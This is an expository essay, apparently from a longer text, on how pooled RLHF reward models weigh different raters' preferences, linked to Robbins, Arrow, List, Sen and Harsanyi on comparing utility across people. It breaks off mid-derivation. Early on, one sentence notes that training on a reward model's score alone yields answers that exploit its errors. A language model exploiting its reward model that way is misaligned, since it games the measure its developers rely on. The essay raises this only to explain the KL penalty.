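# How pooled reward models compare the strength of different people's preferences

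## What a pooled reward model does with many people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. RLHF is useful when people can tell which of two answers is better but nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good. Developers use the judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

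The raters who make the judgments do not all want the same things. Developers usually pool the raters' choices, fitting one reward model to all of them without recording who made which choice. A pooled reward model gives an answer the same score whoever reads it.

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games and became famous through ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer training process. The *RLHF Book*, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Preference training is still the main way to train tone, style and other qualities that no program can check.

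### From choices to scores to behaviour

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairwise comparisons, 36 for a ranking of nine answers, and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

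A label is one recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt. Some interfaces ask raters for a graded judgment, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone reduces it to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

The link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score of answer y. The chance that a rater chooses y over another answer y′ is

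P(y over y′) = s(r(y) − r(y′)), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function s turns any number into a probability. If y scores 2 and y′ scores 1, the gap is 1, and s(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose y 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only gaps matter, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang's team had to pick one by convention. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula "a useful approximation".

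Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the average of −log s(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose n raters judge the same pair, k of them choose y, and nothing else constrains the two scores. If d is y's score minus the other answer's, the slope of the total loss with respect to d is n·s(d) − k, which is zero when s(d) = k/n. The best fit therefore reproduces the observed share. If three raters in four choose y, for example, d is ln 3, or about 1.10. Real reward models only approximate this, because one network scores the answers to every prompt. Most pairs in the InstructGPT data also had a single label, so the network estimates the shares from similar pairs elsewhere.

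In the last step, developers train the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty. They include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and training on its score alone leads to answers that exploit its errors. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, the ideal solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r(y)/τ), where r(y) is the answer's score. A score gap of d between two answers therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(d/τ), so small gaps have large effects when τ is small.

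Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same formula but calculates a response's score from the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old models give it. It therefore settles disagreements between raters in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point explicitly.

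### When disagreement is not noise

The formula has no term for the rater and uses the same r to predict everyone's choices. The usual justification is that each answer has a true quality, which raters perceive with random error. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. On this view, two raters who disagree are like two readings of the same thermometer, and pooling more readings gives a better estimate. This is reasonable for a question with a correct answer that a careless rater may miss.

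A pooled reward model fits much of the data badly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets where several raters had judged each pair. They set aside cases in which the raters reported only ties or slight preferences, and raters still disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while outright errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. Over three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt that people could reasonably read in two ways.

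The same researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on this data. The score gaps were about as large on pairs where raters split as on pairs where they agreed, even when the training used every individual label. Under the k/n rule, the gaps should have been small where raters split, so the scores did not faithfully reflect even the disagreement.

Some disagreements are about values rather than length. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on the user's faith, while others want a secular one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and asked them to choose among replies that reflected different values. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial share clearly leaned traditional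 and another substantial share clearly leaned secular.

Not every split label reveals a conflict of this kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some raters have no settled preference about the pair and choose only because the task requires it. Their labels are noise, or close to it. But when two raters have firm and opposite preferences, there is no true quality that either could have misjudged. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, conclude that fitting a reward model is then no longer only estimation but also a way of combining preferences. The arithmetic is the same, but the fitted score now settles a dispute, which the formula was not designed to do.

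Ouyang's team raised this difficulty early, writing that when raters disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". Their own raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They suggested, for example, that when text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

### What utility measures

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a setup familiar to economists. Each rater i has a utility function u_i that assigns a number to every answer, and the developer fits a single reward model r to the choices that all these functions produce. How much sense it makes to trade one rater's utility against another's depends on what the numbers mean.

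Ordinal utility records only the order of a person's preferences. If Ada ranks three answers first, second and third, the utilities 3, 2, 1 describe her as well as 100, 2, 1. Most of economic theory needs only this ordering. With cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the differences also have meaning. If Ada's cardinal utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the difference between her first and second choices matters far more to her than the difference between her second and third. A cardinal scale still has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale, so adding a constant to all of Ada's numbers or multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent.

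Introspection is a weak basis for measuring such differences, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure them from choices between gambles. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains the idea in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an encyclopedia entry. To learn whether Ada's preference for A over B is stronger than her preference for C over D, we can have her choose between two coin flips. The first gives her A or D, and the second gives her B or C. If her utilities for A, B, C and D are 9, 3, 8 and 6, the first flip has an expected utility of (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5 and the second (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5. She chooses the first because the difference in utility between A and B (6) is larger than the difference between C and D (2).

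Utilities of this kind exist for anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a numerical reward, but he doubts that raters meet the conditions, since their preferences drift as they work and depend on how the interface presents the choice. Even if every rater were perfectly consistent, the justification would still have a gap, because the theorem gives each rater a separate utility function with its own arbitrary unit and provides no way to convert one rater's units into another's.

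### Comparing within a person and between people

Three questions are easy to run together here:

- How strongly does one person prefer A to B, compared with C to D?
- Whose gain is larger, Ada's or Ben's?
- Who is better off, Ada or Ben?

We can use the coin flips to answer the question about one person's preferences but not the other two questions, because no gamble that Ada takes or refuses shows how her gains compare with Ben's.

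The two questions about Ada and Ben also differ from each other. Suppose a common scale exists, and one change would take Ada from 2 to 3 on it while another would take Ben from 8 to 12. Ben's gain is larger, but Ada is worse off than Ben both before and after. In Harsanyi's everyday example, someone who gives a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy the concert most is comparing gains, and need not ask which friend has the happier life.

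Ethical theories differ in which comparisons between people they require. Utilitarianism, which aims at the largest sum of utilities, requires comparing people's gains but not their levels of utility. If Ada's utilities all rise by 50, every option's total rises by 50 and the ranking of options doesn't change. John Rawls's maximin principle, which puts the worst-off person first, requires comparing levels but not gains.

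Anyone who compares gains in utility between people is committed to cardinal utility. Harsanyi argues that if Ada can compare each of her gains with Ben's, she can use his gains to measure her own, so her utility differences have sizes. Comparing levels of utility does not require this, so someone who accepts only ordinal utility can still hold that Ada is worse off than Ben.

### Two raters and one score

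In the example of the grieving user, suppose Ada prefers the religious reply and Ben prefers the secular one. Ada gains a if the model gives the religious reply instead of the secular one, and Ben gains b from the opposite change. The pooled reward model gives each reply one score, and the gap d = r(religious) − r(secular) must be positive, negative or zero.

If d is positive, training moves the language model towards the religious reply for every user, including Ben. This raises the sum of the two raters' utilities only if a is greater than b. If d is negative, the model moves the other way, which raises the sum only if b is greater than a. If d is zero, training leaves the odds between the replies unchanged, which is neutral only if the two gains are equal. Whatever the value of d, a single score therefore amounts to an answer about how the two gains compare, even if nobody involved in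 the training considered the question.

If Ada and Ben contribute one label each, the share choosing the religious reply is one half, so the fitted gap between the two replies' scores is zero. This correctly forecasts what a randomly drawn rater will choose, without comparing how much each person gains. The problem arises when developers treat the score as something to maximise rather than only as a forecast.

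Suppose a third rater, Cleo, agrees with Ada. The share is now two thirds and the gap is ln 2, about 0.69. If the starting model gave the religious reply 20% of the time and the secular one 80%, then with τ = 1 the odds of the religious reply double from 1:4 to 1:2, and it appears 33% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and it appears 99.6% of the time. This shift raises total utility only if Ben loses less from it than Ada and Cleo gain together. If all three always choose the reply they prefer, their labels are the same whether or not his loss is smaller.

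A developer who pools the labels and then describes the score as a measure of how good an answer is for people in general takes a position on how much Ben's preference counts against Ada's. A developer could avoid this comparison by giving each rater a separate score and each user a separate model, and some researchers build personalised reward models. A developer could also call the procedure a vote, in which every label counts once regardless of how much anyone gains.

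A pooled reward model compares people's preferences by giving a weight to each rater's strength of preference. These weights follow from the mathematics of the fit, not from anyone's decision about fairness. The remaining questions are how pooling compares one person's gain with another's and whether that comparison can be defended. Economists were debating the second question long before anyone trained a reward model.

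## Why Robbins and Arrow ruled out comparing satisfactions across people

Many British economists of the early twentieth century believed that economics supported taxing the rich to help the poor. Their argument compared satisfactions across people, because it assumed that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics argued in 1932 that no science could establish this. Two decades later, the American economist Kenneth Arrow assumed that such comparisons were impossible and asked how a group could rank its options without them. He proved that no method meets all of a few conditions that seem mild.

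### Robbins's argument

In chapter VI of his book, Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), broke the case for redistribution into steps so that he could point to the faulty one:

1. The more a person has of anything, the less that person values an extra unit of it. Economists call this the law of diminishing marginal utility.
2. So the more income a person has, the less that person values extra income.
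3. So extra income is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.
4. So a transfer from rich to poor raises total utility, provided it does not reduce production much.
5. So such transfers are "economically justified".

Robbins accepted the law as a description of how one person values more or less of the same thing. He objected to step 3 because it compares two people, whereas the earlier steps compare the same person at a low income and at a high income.

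Suppose Ada earns £20,000 and Ben earns £100,000, and each person's utility is the logarithm of income, so both value an extra pound less as they grow richer. If a government moves £1,000 from Ben to Ada, she gains ln(21/20), or about 0.049, and he loses ln(100/99), or about 0.010, so total utility rises. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his choices, including choices between gambles. But his loss is now about 0.10, so the same transfer lowers the total. Diminishing marginal utility holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether the transfer raises total utility.

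Robbins thought that no observation could show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. Suppose two observers disagree about whether Ada prefers one good to another at given prices. They can ask her, or offer her the choice and watch. Now suppose they disagree about whether Ada gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than Ben gets from £2,000. Asking does not help, because Ada and Ben may each insist that their own satisfaction is greater. A blood test would measure blood rather than satisfaction. Introspection fails too, since neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people."

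Robbins knew that people compare one another's satisfactions every day, but they do so differently in different times and places, and he took this as evidence that the comparisons rest on convention. Western democracies, for example, assume when they set taxes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We might call this view hateful or warn that it leads to civil strife, but we could not show that it was false or that our own was true. Robbins's argument depends mainly on this lack of any test, because the variety of conventions is weak evidence on its own, given that people have also disagreed about plain matters of fact.

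Robbins added that economists could stop comparing satisfactions across people and lose little of the rest of their theory. To explain why a customer buys a loaf for sixpence, an economist needs to know how the customer ranks the loaf against other uses of the money, and how the baker ranks the sixpence against the loaf. The economist doesn't need to know whether the customer gains more than the baker.

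Robbins also rejected the move from step 4 to step 5. Even if a transfer raised total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to make it. That conclusion also requires a duty to raise the total, and he thought no economic finding could establish such a duty.

### What Robbins allowed

Critics attacked this part of the book more than any other. In the preface to the 1935 edition Robbins stood by it, writing that such comparisons involve "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact". He denied that he wanted economists to keep quiet about ethics. He had written that distinguishing botany from aesthetics does not mean botanists should have no views on the layout of gardens.

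Robbins explained himself further in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, where he called the practical consequences of their disagreement "very slender". He described his own approach to politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and found political calculations that do not treat people as equals usually revolting. He was content for economists to assume that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction and to work out what follows. He asked only that they state their conclusion conditionally, saying that if people have equal capacities for satisfaction, then a given transfer raises social welfare. He thought the justification for the assumption was "more ethical than scientific". *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, a Mises Wire article from an institute that promotes the Austrian school of economics, quotes the main passages.

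In the tax example, if we assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, we don't multiply Ben's utilities by ten, so the transfer raises the total. Robbins and the economists he criticised could therefore support the same tax. They disagreed about whether an economist could recommend it without making an ethical assumption.

### Meaningless, untestable or a value judgement

Readers have found three different claims in Robbins: that comparisons of satisfaction between people are meaningless, that nobody can test them, and that they are value judgements.

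The claim that comparisons of satisfaction across people are meaningless comes more from the philosophy of the period than from Robbins. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) recounts that the logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s, held that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it. The economist Paul Samuelson applied much the same test to economic assumptions in 1947. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later wrote that Robbins had persuaded the whole economics profession that comparisons of utility are "meaningless", a reading that Mises Wire disputes. The *Essay* counts against Putnam's reading, because Robbins wrote that the assumptions behind the case for redistribution can never be verified "whether they are true or false", and a meaningless statement is neither true nor false.

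The other two claims do appear in the *Essay*, within a few pages of each other. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, points out that they are in tension. If a comparison is a factual claim that nobody can test, then it is not an ethical claim, and separating economics from ethics does not exclude it. If it is an ethical claim, economists can still study it rigorously, as they have since done by working out which comparisons each ethical rule requires. This is a fair criticism of the 1932 text, but the reply of 1938 suggests how the two claims might be reconciled. Whether Ben's utilities are larger than Ada's may be a fact that nobody can discover, but a government still has to tax him at some rate, and choosing what to assume about him is then an ethical decision.

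The three claims have different consequences for a developer with a pooled dataset. In the earlier example of three people judging replies to a grieving user, Ada and Cleo chose the religious reply and Ben chose the secular one.

If comparisons of satisfaction between people are meaningless, then so is the claim that the religious reply gives these three people more utility on average, and no further data could change that. The developer could still treat the score as a forecast or a vote, but a proof that one training method yields higher average utility than another would be about invented numbers.

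If comparisons are meaningful but untestable, Ben's loss from the religious reply really is larger or smaller than Ada and Cleo's combined gains, but no one can tell which from the labels. A million more labels would make the estimated share of raters who choose each reply more precise, but would not answer this question. The developer's claim about average utility could therefore be false without anyone finding out. The developer could follow Robbins's advice and state the claim as a conditional that names the assumption about raters it depends on.

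If comparisons are value judgements, the weight that the model gives to Ben's preference is a policy, like a tax rate. A developer cannot defend it by showing that the model predicts new labels accurately, because accuracy measures how well the model forecasts choices, not how much Ben's loss should count. Somebody has to choose the weight and give reasons for it. For example, the InstructGPT researchers suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

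### List's reply

The philosopher Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that evidence cannot settle comparisons between people but denies that this makes them impossible. He relies on a distinction between two ideas:

- A claim is *underdetermined* if it is consistent with all the evidence but does not follow from it, so that a rival claim fits the evidence equally well.
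- A claim is *indeterminate* if it is underdetermined and, in addition, there is no fact about which of the rival claims is correct.

There is a definite answer to how many people were in Rome at noon on a particular day in 100 BC, even though no surviving evidence determines it. The same may be true of how strong Ben's preference is compared with Ada's. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* adopts List's definitions and also argues that evidence can fail to settle a comparison without giving us any reason to doubt that there is a fact about it.

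List goes further and argues that comparisons would be possible even if there were no such fact. He draws on W. V. Quine's work on translation. In Quine's example, a linguist hears speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" also fits what the speakers do, provided the linguist adjusts the translations of other sentences to match. Quine held that no possible evidence could decide between complete schemes of translation, and that there is no further fact about which one is correct. People still translate successfully because they use convention and simplicity to settle on one scheme. List thinks we can choose a scheme for assigning utilities in a similar way.

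He then considers how much we could learn from far more evidence than anyone could collect. Complete knowledge of everyone's rankings and choices between gambles would still leave each person's utility scale with its own zero and unit. Adding physical and behavioural signs of utility, such as facial expressions, heart rate, brain activity or how readily a person picks one option over another, would not be enough on its own to make the scales comparable. If Ada and Ben show the same brain activity when they get what they want, every reading fits both the hypothesis that they gain equally and the hypothesis that Ben gains ten times as much but his brain shows a tenth as much activity for each unit of utility.

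We can rule out the second hypothesis only if we assume that the same reading indicates the same utility in everyone. List describes three attitudes to this assumption. A realist believes it is true, perhaps because utility is itself a certain physical state. A pragmatist, such as Harsanyi, regards it as good scientific practice, since there is no point in assuming hidden differences between people who are alike in every observable way. A sceptic replies that we have no scientific reason to assume hidden similarities either.

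We could also compare satisfactions without physical signs by picking two conditions, such as severe deprivation and having every need met, and stipulating that moving from one to the other is an equal gain for everyone. Suppose Ada's choices between gambles give the two conditions utilities of 0 and 50 on her scale, and Ben's give them 0 and 10 on his. One of Ben's units is then worth five of Ada's, and we can convert all their other utilities at the same rate. This stipulation is an ethical judgment, but it is not arbitrary, because we can give reasons for treating those two conditions as important.

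List concedes Robbins's main premise that no test can settle the comparison, and Robbins was already willing in 1938 to make the kind of assumption List describes. List adds an exact account of which assumption yields which comparison, and one or two assumptions are enough. The analogy with translation has a weakness. Ben may suffer a good deal if a developer assumes, for simplicity, that his preferences are no stronger than anyone else's, whereas nobody suffers if linguists settle on "rabbit" because it is simpler.

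### Arrow's question

Economists who accepted Robbins's argument looked for standards that required no comparisons between people. One such standard approves any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Arrow's 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* explained why this gives little practical guidance. A government might be able to benefit everyone by abolishing a tax and making suitable payments, but many different sets of payments would do so, and the standard offers no way to choose between them. Arrow also rejected Nicholas Kaldor's proposal to approve any change whose winners could compensate the losers, because that test can favour each of two options over the other.

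Arrow wanted to know whether any method could turn individual rankings into a group ranking. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he took the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a stronger claim than any in Robbins's chapter. He also thought that measuring each person's utility separately would not help a method combine preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, even if we could measure how strongly Ada and Ben each feel, nobody could say how much stronger her preference must be to outweigh his opposite one.

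Majority voting is an obvious way to combine rankings, but the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that it can fail. Suppose there is a third reply to the grieving user, a practical one that explains how to arrange a funeral, and the three raters rank the replies from best to worst as follows:

- Ada: religious, secular, practical
- Ben: secular, practical, religious
- Cleo: practical, religious, secular

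Two of three raters prefer the religious reply to the secular one, two prefer the secular reply to the practical one, and two prefer the practical reply to the religious one. Each reply loses to another by majority vote, so there is no overall winner.

### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had studied particular voting methods and found faults in each. Arrow instead listed the properties that any acceptable method should have. In the form that is now standard, his conditions are:

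- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.
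- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting satisfies all of them except social ordering.

The proof is short if there are only two people, Ada and Ben, and neither is ever indifferent between two replies. Suppose the group sides with Ada whenever she prefers the religious reply to the secular one and Ben prefers the reverse. Suppose also that Ada ranks the replies religious, secular, practical, and Ben ranks them secular, practical, religious. The group puts the religious reply above the secular one because it sides with Ada, and the secular reply above the practical one because both people do. It must therefore put the religious reply above the practical one. Ada and Ben disagree about that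 pair, and by independence nothing else in their rankings can affect the outcome. So the group also sides with Ada whenever she prefers the religious reply to the practical one and Ben prefers the reverse. Similar steps extend her power to every pair, which makes her a dictator.

The same reasoning applies to Ben, so if neither is a dictator, the group must treat every disagreement as a tie. Now suppose Ada ranks the replies religious, secular, practical, and Ben ranks them practical, religious, secular. Both prefer the religious reply to the secular one, so the group does too. They disagree about how the practical reply compares with each of the others, so the group ties it with both. But if the religious and secular replies both tie with the practical one, they must tie with each other, which contradicts the group's preference for the religious reply over the secular one. So no method can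 meet all the conditions.

### How independence shuts out strength of preference

Arrow's set-up excludes strength of preference in two ways. The more obvious one is that the method receives only rankings, so it must treat Ben the same whether he slightly prefers the secular reply or would find the religious one deeply upsetting.

Rankings still contain a hint about the strength of preferences. If Ben places another reply between the secular and religious ones, we might guess that he cares more about the difference than he would if they were next to each other. Some voting methods use this hint. In the Borda count, each person gives two points to their first choice out of three, one point to their second and none to their third. With the rankings that produced the circle, every reply gets three points. Now suppose Ben moves the practical reply from second place to last, so that his ranking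 is secular, religious, practical. The religious reply gets four points, the secular reply three and the practical reply two. The religious reply now beats the secular one, even though nobody has changed which of the two they prefer. The independence condition forbids this, so it rules out using the only hint about strength left in the rankings.

Pooled reward models break the condition in the same way. Suppose the developer collects the same number of labels from each of the three raters on each of the three pairs, and each rater always chooses the reply they prefer. Under the first set of rankings, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score. After Ben's change, it scores the religious reply about 0.47 higher than the secular one. A reward model gives each reply a number, so its ranking can never be circular, but it violates independence.

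Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after people have voted. He thought the officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and use the rest of each voter's list, so that the result does not depend on the date of the death. In his example, a club elects one of four candidates by a points system, and candidate x beats candidate z by ten points to eight. Every voter ranks candidate y below x, yet x and z tie when the officials cross out y.

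The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this example does not quite fit the condition. In the example, an option disappears while people's preferences stay the same, but the condition concerns what happens when preferences change and the options stay the same. The case of AI answers supports the condition better, because the number of replies that fall between the secular and religious ones in Ben's ranking depends partly on which replies the language model happened to generate, so it is a poor guide to how much he cares. However, the condition is very restrictive. Arrow recognised that under it "all methods of social choice are of the type of voting", in a general sense.

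### Extended sympathy

Arrow later discussed a different kind of comparison in the 1963 edition of his book and in a 1977 article. It relies on "extended sympathy", the ability to judge that it is better to be one person in one situation than another person in another. For example, an observer might judge that being Ben and getting the religious reply is worse than being Ada and getting the secular one.

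Such judgements compare levels of utility, so they are enough for Rawls's maximin principle but not for adding or averaging utilities. Different observers may also make different judgements, and we would then need a way to combine those too.

### Sen's classes of utility information

Amartya Sen brought all these positions into one framework in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). In his framework, a rule for ranking options starts with each person's utility function instead of each person's ranking. How much information the functions contain depends on which changes to their numbers we treat as making no difference. A rule is acceptable only if its results stay the same under all of those changes.

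In the table, u_i is the utility function of person i, f is any function that preserves order, a is any number and b is any positive number. A subscript i on f, a or b means that we can choose it separately for each person.

| Class | Changes that make no difference | What we can compare between people | Rules that the class permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | u_i becomes f_i(u_i) | Nothing | Majority voting, Borda count |
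| Cardinal without comparison | u_i becomes a_i + b_i·u_i | Nothing | The same voting rules, and rules that first stretch each person's utilities to a common range |
| Level comparable | u_i becomes f(u_i) | Who is better off | Maximin |
| Unit comparable | u_i becomes a_i + b·u_i | Whose gain is larger | Sum or average of utilities |
| Fully comparable | u_i becomes a + b·u_i | Both | Sum, maximin, and mixtures of the two |

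Every rule in the first two rows breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Maximin and the sum of utilities satisfy all of them, once we restate the conditions for utility functions. List adds another comparison, whether each person is above or below a zero that means the same for everyone. He observes that, among the classes he considers, we can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if and only if we can compare people's levels, their gains, or whether they are above or below the shared zero.

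Suppose the religious reply gives Ada a utility of 6 and Ben a utility of 5, while the secular reply gives Ada 2 and Ben 8. We can apply each kind of change to these utilities and check whether the religious reply still has the higher sum and the higher minimum.

| Change to the numbers | Sum: religious, secular | Lowest: religious, secular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11, 10 | 5, 2 |
| Add 5 to Ada's utilities | 16, 15 | 5, 7 |
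| Square everyone's utilities | 61, 68 | 25, 4 |
| Double Ben's utilities | 16, 18 | 6, 2 |

Adding 5 to Ada's utilities changes only her zero. The sum still favours the religious reply, but maximin now favours the secular one, so maximin needs a common zero. Squaring the four original numbers keeps them in the same order. Maximin still favours the religious reply, but the sum switches to the secular one, so adding requires more than a ranking of levels. Doubling Ben's original utilities changes his unit relative to Ada's, and the sum again switches to the secular reply. An economist who says that Ben's unit is arbitrary therefore cannot say which reply has the higher total.

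### Why cardinal utility does not escape Arrow's result

Arrow left out strength of preference. Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds if we measure each person's cardinal utility through choices between gambles, as long as we cannot compare one person's utilities with another's.

Suppose Ada's cardinal utilities are 9 for the religious reply, 3 for the secular reply and 1 for the practical one. Her preference for the religious reply over the secular one is three times as strong as her preference for the secular reply over the practical one, but calculating this ratio requires her utilities for all three. When the group compares the religious and secular replies, under the independence condition it can use only her utilities for those two, 9 and 3.

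By changing the zero and unit of Ada's scale, we can turn her 9 and 3 into any two numbers, as long as the larger one comes first. For example, subtracting 3 and dividing by 6 gives 1 and 0, and multiplying those by 1,000 gives 1,000 and 0. We can rescale Ben's numbers separately in the same way. These changes preserve only which of the two replies each person prefers. That is ordinal information, so Arrow's proof still applies.

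We can avoid the impossibility in two ways. The first is to drop independence and use the other options to set each person's unit, for instance by rescaling everyone's utilities so that their best reply scores 1 and their worst scores 0. This still compares people, since it treats the difference between best and worst as equally important to everyone. The second is to keep independence and assume some comparison from the start. Measuring individual raters better isn't enough, because it yields only cardinal utilities that can't be compared across people.

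### What averaging utilities requires

Averaging raters' utilities requires unit comparability, just as summing them does, because the average and the sum rank the options the same way for a fixed group of raters. This means the developer needs a conversion rate between raters' units, but not a common zero.

In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that if we can compare different people's gains in utility but not their levels, ranking options by the sum of utilities is the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions with two of them strengthened. Their stronger Pareto condition requires the group to prefer an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and to be indifferent between two options if everyone is. They replaced non-dictatorship with anonymity, which means that swapping two people's utilities doesn't change the group's ranking.

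An example with two people shows why. The conditions together imply that only the utilities matter. Suppose one option gives Ada 7 and Ben 2, and another gives Ada 4 and Ben 5, so both add up to 9. Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 4 from both of Ada's numbers and 2 from both of Ben's. The first option now gives Ada 3 and Ben 0, while the second gives Ada 0 and Ben 3. The two options differ only in who gets which number, so by anonymity they are equally good. If we now raise Ada's utility from the first option, that option has the larger total, and the group must prefer it because it is better for Ada than before and no worse for Ben.

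This theorem gives a strong reason to add utilities once we have comparable units, but it does not help us find those units. Under anonymity, one unit of Ada's utility counts the same as one unit of Ben's. If we have measured Ben's utilities in the wrong unit, we will maximise the wrong total.

Weighting the raters does not avoid the problem. Giving Ben's utilities a weight of 2 has the same effect on the total as measuring them in units half as large. Any procedure that weights people's utilities therefore sets a rate of exchange between them, even if its designers never meant to compare anyone. Sen showed that rough limits on this rate, rather than an exact value, can be enough to rank some options. But the raters' choices alone do not determine those limits, so somebody has to supply them.

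## Harsanyi's two arguments for adding utilities

When people's utilities share a unit, there is a strong case for ranking options by total utility. John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding utilities that start from choices under risk, not from a shared unit. One is a theorem about any social ranking that handles risk consistently and respects unanimous preferences. The other is a thought experiment about an observer who might turn out to be anyone. Neither argument determines how many of Ada's units equal one of Ben's.

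### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a result that economists now call the aggregation theorem. It concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every person has a ranking of prospects, and there is also a social ranking, which we can think of as the moral judgments of one person. The theorem has three conditions:

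1. Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking ties them.

Under these conditions there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c such that, for every prospect x,

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

Here uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and W is a utility of the same kind for the social ranking.

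The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of prospects and contain no cycles. Small enough changes in probability must not reverse a preference. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides of a comparison must not change which side is better. Economists call this last axiom independence, but it differs from Arrow's independence condition.

Condition 3 allows perverse results. A social ranking that subtracts Ben's utility from Ada's satisfies it, because if both are indifferent between two prospects, the subtraction gives the same result for both prospects. The usual fix, which D'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, is to require that the social ranking also favour any prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, which makes every weight positive.

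### Why the result is a sum

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two people with very little mathematics, and we can adapt its proof to Ada and Ben. Suppose a chatbot answers Ada and Ben separately, so they can get different replies. Ada's utilities are 1 for the religious reply, 0.25 for the secular one and 0 for the practical one. Ben's are 1 for the secular reply, 0.1 for the religious one and 0 for the practical one. W(a, b) is the social utility of an outcome that gives Ada utility a and Ben utility b, and we set W(0, 0) to zero.

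Now compare two coin flips:

- **Together:** on heads both people get their favourite reply, and on tails both get the practical one.
- **Apart:** on heads Ada gets her favourite and Ben gets the practical reply, and on tails it is the other way round.

Each person has a 50% chance of their favourite reply in both cases, so both are indifferent, and the social ranking must tie the two flips. Their expected social utilities are therefore equal:

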